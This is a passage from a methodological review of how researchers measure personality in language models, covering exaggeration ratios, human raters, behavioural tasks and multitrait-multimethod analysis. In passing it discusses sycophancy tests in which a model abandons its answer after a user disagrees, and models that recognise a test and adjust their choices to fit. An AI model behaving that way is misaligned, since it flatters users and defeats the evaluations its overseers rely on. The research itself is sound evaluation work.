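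The average F1 for personality also fell among classifiers that used the whole text, from 0.658 to 0.602, although few individual classifiers had significant losses. Human texts that a model has polished are therefore a poor baseline for markers such as long words, even when they still contain some evidence of the author's personality.

### Measuring caricature against human writing

With suitable markers, researchers can measure how much a model exaggerates:

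1. Choose the markers before looking at the generated texts. Each should correlate with self-reported traits in human writing, preferably in more than one study.
2. Collect human texts written for a similar purpose, without help from a model, and of similar length to the generated ones.
3. Calculate how far apart the texts written to show high and low levels of the trait are on each marker, and divide by the standard deviation of the human texts.
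4. Divide the result by the difference between people who are high and low on the trait.

The human difference follows from the published correlation r. If the trait is normally distributed, people in the top and bottom thirds are on average 2.18 standard deviations apart, so their texts should differ by 2.18 × r standard deviations on the marker. The ratio is then

exaggeration = (high mean − low mean) / (human SD × 2.18 × r)

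In people, the use of negative emotion words correlates with neuroticism at r = 0.19, and high and low scorers differ by 0.41 standard deviations. In an invented example, such words make up 6.1% of a model's anxious texts and 1.3% of its calm ones, and the human standard deviation is 1.2 percentage points. The model's difference is then 4.0 standard deviations, nearly ten times the human one. If the prompt asked for extreme anxiety, a fairer comparison is with people two standard deviations above and below the average in neuroticism. They should differ by 4 × 0.19, or 0.76, standard deviations, so the model's difference would still be about five times as large.

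Using the human standard deviation in step 3 is important because generated texts tend to be uniform. Dividing by their own small standard deviation would mix two properties of caricature, intensity and uniformity. Researchers can measure uniformity separately by comparing the two standard deviations.

Han and colleagues don't report standard deviations, but their figures still allow a rough comparison with people. In small talk, highly agreeable agents scored 5.7 percentage points higher on positive emotion words than disagreeable ones. The strongest correlation between any word category and a self-reported trait in the Koutsoumpis meta-analysis was 0.14, which corresponds to a difference of 0.31 standard deviations between people in the top and bottom thirds of the trait. For that difference to equal 5.7 points, the standard deviation among people would have to be almost 19 points. That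 is hardly credible for a category that makes up about 10% of the words of even the most cheerful agents. Comparing the agents with people at the extremes of the trait lowers the required standard deviation to about 10 points, which is still implausible. If the counts are right, the agents greatly exaggerated how people with these traits talk.

The ratio has no established cutoff, and it becomes unstable when the human correlation is small. With 2,348 essays, the 95% interval around 0.19 runs from about 0.15 to 0.23, so the tenfold exaggeration in the example could be between eightfold and twelvefold. For a marker that correlates at only 0.05, the interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.09, and the ratio would be almost meaningless. Relying on a few of the stronger markers is therefore better than using dozens of weak ones.

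A ratio near 1 does not prove valid expression. A developer could train a model to match people's word counts, which would make the check stop working, much as a relevance judge does once developers build it into their search systems. Word counts also can't show whether words suit their context, since a joke adds the same number of words to a letter of condolence as to a birthday card.

### What a count cannot show about one text

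These comparisons work because they average over many texts. If a single essay is one standard deviation above average in negative emotion words, and the correlation is 0.19, then its author's expected neuroticism is 0.19 standard deviations above average. The probability that the author is above average in neuroticism is only about 58%. The equivalent probability is 68% for the most accurate predictions by Schwartz and colleagues, which were for openness. Their volunteers had written an average of more than 4,000 words each.

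A chat model's reply is usually short. In a reply of 50 words, one extra "happy" adds two percentage points to the score for positive emotion. A high count in one reply doesn't show that the reply is a caricature, because some outgoing people write with that many cheerful words. If a reply has none of the words that mark a trait, that is equally weak evidence that the trait is missing.

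## Behaviour, human raters and the design of an independent test

Researchers usually check a model judge against human ratings. These are the right evidence of how a chatbot comes across, but much weaker evidence of how it will act, because people hold stereotypes too.

### What agreement with people is worth

In the earlier score equation, the judge had invented weights of 0.3 on valid expression and 0.8 on the shared component. Suppose that a human reader's weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The correlation between judge and reader is then

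0.3 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.12 + 0.48 = 0.60

Four fifths of the 0.60 correlation comes from the shared component, and the reader correlates with valid expression at only 0.40, yet many researchers would accept 0.60 as human validation.

Averaging over several readers cancels their individual errors:

| Readers averaged | Correlation with the judge | Correlation with valid expression |
|---|---|---|
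| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Unlimited | 0.83 | 0.55 |

The average reader becomes a somewhat better guide to valid expression. The judge also looks more accurate, although its correlation with valid expression is still 0.30.

Knowing a person doesn't necessarily make someone a more accurate rater of their personality. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) discusses a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates. The ratings for courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, almost as highly as repeated ratings of a single trait would. Yet each correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The test was unreliable, but correcting for unreliability in both the test and the ratings would raise the correlation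 for courtesy only from 0.13 to about 0.27. The children had apparently rated how much they approved of each classmate.

### Users' impressions of 500 chatbots

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o, each combining one of 100 personality descriptions with one of five jobs, such as interviewing a candidate or planning a trip. Each chatbot answered three Big Five questionnaires, and one person rated its personality after working with it.

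The chatbots' scores on the three questionnaires correlated with one another at about 0.85. They correlated with the users' ratings at 0.58 for agreeableness but only 0.20 to 0.33 for the other traits. Contreras found an even weaker correlation between self-reports and human ratings, averaging 0.09.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because only one person rated each chatbot. If two users of the same chatbot would have agreed at 0.30, the top of the range that Tskhay and Rule found for readers, a single user's ratings could correlate with the chatbot's real manner at no more than √0.30, or 0.55. Correcting for this would raise the correlation of 0.20 to 0.37. The correlation for agreeableness, 0.58, is already above the 0.55 limit, so users must have agreed at more than 0.30 on that trait.

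The chatbot's job also affected how well users could see each trait. In the job interviews, users gave the chatbots designed to be agreeable an average of 4.20 out of 5 for agreeableness, and the disagreeable ones 1.57. The chatbots designed to be extraverted averaged 3.70 for extraversion, and the introverted ones 3.40. An interviewer has many chances to be rude but few to be outgoing, whereas on a questionnaire a chatbot can repeat its instructions whatever its job.

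Users' personality ratings were also much more closely related to how they felt about the conversation than self-reported traits were. In travel planning, perceived conscientiousness correlated with the quality of the experience at 0.76, while no self-reported trait exceeded 0.17 in any job. But the same person rated both the personality and the experience, so a pleasant conversation could have raised both scores.

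### Tests of what models choose

A behavioural test gives the target model a decision or task and records what it does. If a fixed rule turns the result into a score, the score doesn't depend on a judge's idea of the trait. But researchers still decide which choices count as, say, agreeable, and the target may recognise what they are testing.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in 12 instruction-tuned models, meaning models trained to follow instructions. They included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since replaced. The tasks measured:

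- *risk-taking*: how many of 32 cards the model turns over when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them;
- *social bias*: whether it pairs names from one social group with more favourable words;
- *honesty*: whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and whether it gives the same confidence on review;
- *sycophancy*: whether it changes its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagrees.

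Research on people supplied the expected direction of each link between a trait and a task. Extraverts, for example, should take more risks. Only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. The largest Qwen model matched it in 82% of its links.

This result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, so a model's self-reports varied only with the wording of the system prompt, the randomness setting and the run. Testing whether those small fluctuations predict behaviour is a bit like testing whether a person takes more risks on days when they score themselves slightly higher on a questionnaire. Their experiment with personas is stronger evidence, because the instructions changed the self-reports a lot. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported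 agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on sycophancy. Even so, sycophancy is a debatable test of agreeableness, because an agreeable person may disagree politely without giving up their view.

*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used people to select its tasks. The researchers wrote everyday scenarios for narrow parts of the Big Five, such as sociability and trust. The respondent first gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explains it in about 50 words. The researchers kept a scenario only if people's scores on it correlated with their questionnaire answers, and they revised and retested the ones that failed over three rounds. The 11 surviving scenarios had correlations of 0.21 to 0.54, based on 47 or 94 people. These figures are probably too high. With 94 people, a correlation below about 0.20 is not significant, so scenarios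 that did well by luck were more likely to survive.

GPT-5.4 scores both the tested model's number and its explanation. On 200 responses, its scores were within one point of the median of four human annotators 98.5% of the time, so it applies the rubric much as people do. But the tested model can sound compassionate in its explanation, which could influence the annotators as well as the judge. Scoring only the number by a fixed rule would avoid this problem.

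Yang and colleagues measured the average squared difference between self-reported and behavioural scores. The square root of that average is about 0.67 points on a five-point scale for people and 1.24 for the largest Qwen3 model. The smallest had a gap of 0.43, because it gave middling answers to everything. When prompted to name their own traits, consider which ones the situation involved and plan a consistent response, 12 of the 13 models compared had a smaller gap. That may be useful for building characters, but it also means a model can act out a trait in its choices as well as its prose.

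### The same model in different settings

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) profiled models' behaviour without a judge in *Your LLM, Your Style*. They wrote 3,200 scenarios, each with two sensible options, to cover 20 patterns of behaviour. A scenario about organisation might offer a choice between sorting everything into fixed categories first and starting from a loose arrangement. A program recorded which option the model chose. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, which date from 2024.

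Behaviour and questionnaire scores differed by 22.7 percentage points on average. This gap is hard to interpret because there is no reason to expect a model that scores 70% on a questionnaire to choose the organised option 70% of the time.

Comparing settings is more informative. In some scenarios the model was asked what it would do itself, in some it was asked for advice, and in others it carried out a task. Within a setting, two halves of the scenarios produced nearly the same profile (0.93), so the choices weren't random. Profiles from the two kinds of advice, everyday and task-related, correlated at 0.89, but first-person and task profiles correlated at only 0.63. A pipeline like *PERSONA*, which mostly uses requests for advice, may therefore be a poor guide to how the target handles a task.

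Choosing an option in a scenario is still not the same as doing it. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 27,803 records of agents, which are models that use tools to complete tasks in several steps. The records came from 80 models, and the analysis adjusted for the task and for the software that ran the agent. Of 318 features of the agents' actions and wording, the researchers kept the 79 that were stable for each model, carried over between tasks and distinguished one model from another. These formed six dimensions, including how much an agent plans and how talkative it is.

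So models differ in lasting ways, but their Big Five self-reports hardly reflect those differences. The absolute correlations between the questionnaire traits and the six dimensions averaged 0.11. With 80 models, chance alone would produce about 0.09.

These measures depend partly on a language model, because GPT-OSS-120B labelled what the agent was doing at each step. Labelling an action probably leaves less room for stereotypes than rating a trait, and some actions don't need a model's label. For example, a program can check whether an agent ran the tests before reporting that its code worked.

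### Weak links in people, and different links in models

One could object that traits predict people's behaviour poorly too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up to *The Personality Illusion* by the same team, cites work going back to 1968 in which the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. So a model could have a real trait and show almost no sign of it in four or five tasks.

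The team therefore replaced the Big Five with questions about specific intentions, such as how carefully the model intends to turn over cards. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. In the models, the correlation averaged 0.40 on three of the tasks when the questions and the task were in the same conversation. When they were in separate conversations, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty and from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. The overall correlation clearly persisted in only two of the 11 models.

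The objection is therefore partly right, since the Big Five was too broad for this purpose. But a model's sycophancy in one conversation was also unrelated to its sycophancy in the other (−0.02), and a questionnaire can't predict a tendency that doesn't last from one conversation to the next.

Where a tendency does last, researchers can average many acts, as they can with daily diaries. If each act correlates with the trait at r, and the acts have nothing else in common, the average of k acts correlates with the trait at

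r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r²)

For r = 0.20, this gives 0.71 with 25 acts and 0.90 with 100. Few people would sit through 100 different tests, but a model can complete them in an afternoon. The acts should come from varied situations, because 100 card games would mostly measure how the model plays cards.

It is harder to answer the objection that human links between traits and behaviour may not apply to models at all. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used 104 real requests, each with five possible answers. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely each answer matched their own thinking and had completed questionnaires on personality and values. Their questionnaire scores predicted which answers they identified with, even for people whose data the researchers had not used to match answers to traits.

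Song and colleagues then calculated how likely eight open models were to produce each answer. Two Big Five questionnaires ranked a model's traits in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.77. Rankings based on the likely answers correlated with the two questionnaires at only 0.26 and 0.11. These figures are rough because each compares the order of only five traits, and the correlations for individual models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90. Still, a link that researchers had confirmed in people did not reliably carry over to models.

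Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that a scale validated on people needs new evidence before anyone applies it to a model. The same is true of behavioural tasks, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs assume the links found in people also hold for models. A safer test would first establish that a model's conduct in some situations predicts its conduct in others, and only then check whether a judge's scores predict that conduct too. The studies above mostly compare behaviour with self-reports, so they leave open whether judges' scores predict behaviour.

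### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske devised a way to separate a trait from the method used to measure it. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and calculate the correlation between every pair of measures. Agreement between very similar methods is evidence of reliability, while agreement between very different ones is evidence of validity. Campbell and Fiske set four conditions:

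1. Different methods of measuring the same trait should correlate clearly above zero.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different traits measured by different methods.
3. They should also be higher than the ones between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should be related to each other in the same pattern whatever the method.

Suppose that a judge and human readers rate agreeableness and conscientiousness in replies by many targets, and that a program scores the same targets' choices in separate tasks. The judge and the readers have the same weights as before. The choices have a weight of 0.6 on valid expression and none on the shared component. Valid expression of the two traits correlates at 0.2. The shared components correlate at 0.75, because a polite, tidy reply makes a good impression on both. These invented numbers produce the following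 correlations:

| | Judge: agreeable | Judge: conscientious | Readers: agreeable | Readers: conscientious | Choices: agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: conscientious | 0.50 | | | | |
| Readers: agreeable | **0.60** | 0.38 | | | |
| Readers: conscientious | 0.38 | **0.60** | 0.30 | | |
| Choices: agreeable | **0.18** | 0.04 | **0.24** | 0.05 | |
| Choices: conscientious | 0.04 | **0.18** | 0.05 | **0.24** | 0.07 |

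The bold figures are correlations between two measures of the same trait. The judge would pass if the choices were left out. Its correlation of 0.60 with the readers is higher than the 0.38 between different traits measured by different methods. It is also higher than the correlations between the two traits within each method, which are 0.50 and 0.30. The two traits are also positively correlated under both methods. But 0.48 of the 0.60 comes from the shared component.

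The judge's agreeableness scores correlate at 0.18 with agreeable choices but at 0.50 with the judge's own conscientiousness scores, so the third condition isn't met. It isn't met for the readers either, whose corresponding correlations are 0.24 and 0.30. The fourth condition is also in doubt, because the two traits are closely related in the judge's scores but almost unrelated in the choices. Campbell and Fiske thought that failing the third condition was probably typical of research on people, so failing it doesn't make a measure worthless.

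The matrix is therefore only as good as its most independent method. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applied the approach to models, but both of its methods for measuring the Big Five were questionnaires. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) used three methods on models playing assigned personas. Measures of the same trait correlated at 0.73 on average, and 68% of the tests met the first three conditions. Respectfulness always passed, while creative imagination met the third condition in only 18% of its tests. A model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the open-ended answers, so some of the agreement could come from the judge and the target sharing a conception of the traits.

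### Estimating a judge's validity

With a second set of choices from different situations, researchers can estimate how well the judge tracks valid expression. In the example, two such sets would correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Researchers would see only the 0.36, but its square root gives them the weight of 0.6. Dividing the judge's correlation with the choices by this weight gives

0.18 / √0.36 = 0.30

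This is the judge's true weight on valid expression in the example. The same calculation gives 0.40 for the readers. The calculation works only if valid expression is all that the two sets of choices share with each other and with the judge's scores. If the target recognises both sets as tests of agreeableness and adjusts its choices to fit, the result will be wrong.

The targets' instructions should not name the trait. Researchers could instead use different models, differently trained versions of one model, or job descriptions that don't mention personality. The replies and both sets of choices should come from separate conversations, and the researchers should fix the scoring rules in advance. They would need about 240 targets for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.18. Running the same 20 models many times would not make up for having too few targets, because the correlation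 depends on differences between targets.

Human ratings would add to the cost. Zou and colleagues spent $37.41 running the chatbots' questionnaires. Paying their 500 participants $12 an hour for the planned 10 to 15 minutes each comes to $1,000 to $1,500. The table compares the possible anchors and includes a second judge for reference.

| Anchor | What it can certify | Errors it shares with the judge | Cost |
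|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from another model family | The score doesn't depend on one family's quirks | The shared conception of the trait | Very low |
| Human readers or users | How the target comes across | Common stereotypes and halo effects | A few dollars per conversation |
| Self-reports by human writers | The judge can detect writers' self-image in human text | A mistaken self-image that affects both the text and the questionnaire | Moderate, but the data are reusable |
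| Ratings by writers' friends | The judge detects how writers seem to people who know them | Halo effects, and cues from posts that both have read | High |
| Word statistics from human writing | Whether a display is about as strong as in people | Both can mistake imitated markers for the trait | Low once human texts are available |
| Choices scored by a fixed rule | What the target chooses in the situations tested | Few in the scoring, but the target can act out the trait | Low to run, high to design |
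| Records of real tasks | What the target does when nobody is asking about traits | Few with fixed rules, more if a model labels the actions | High to collect and prepare |
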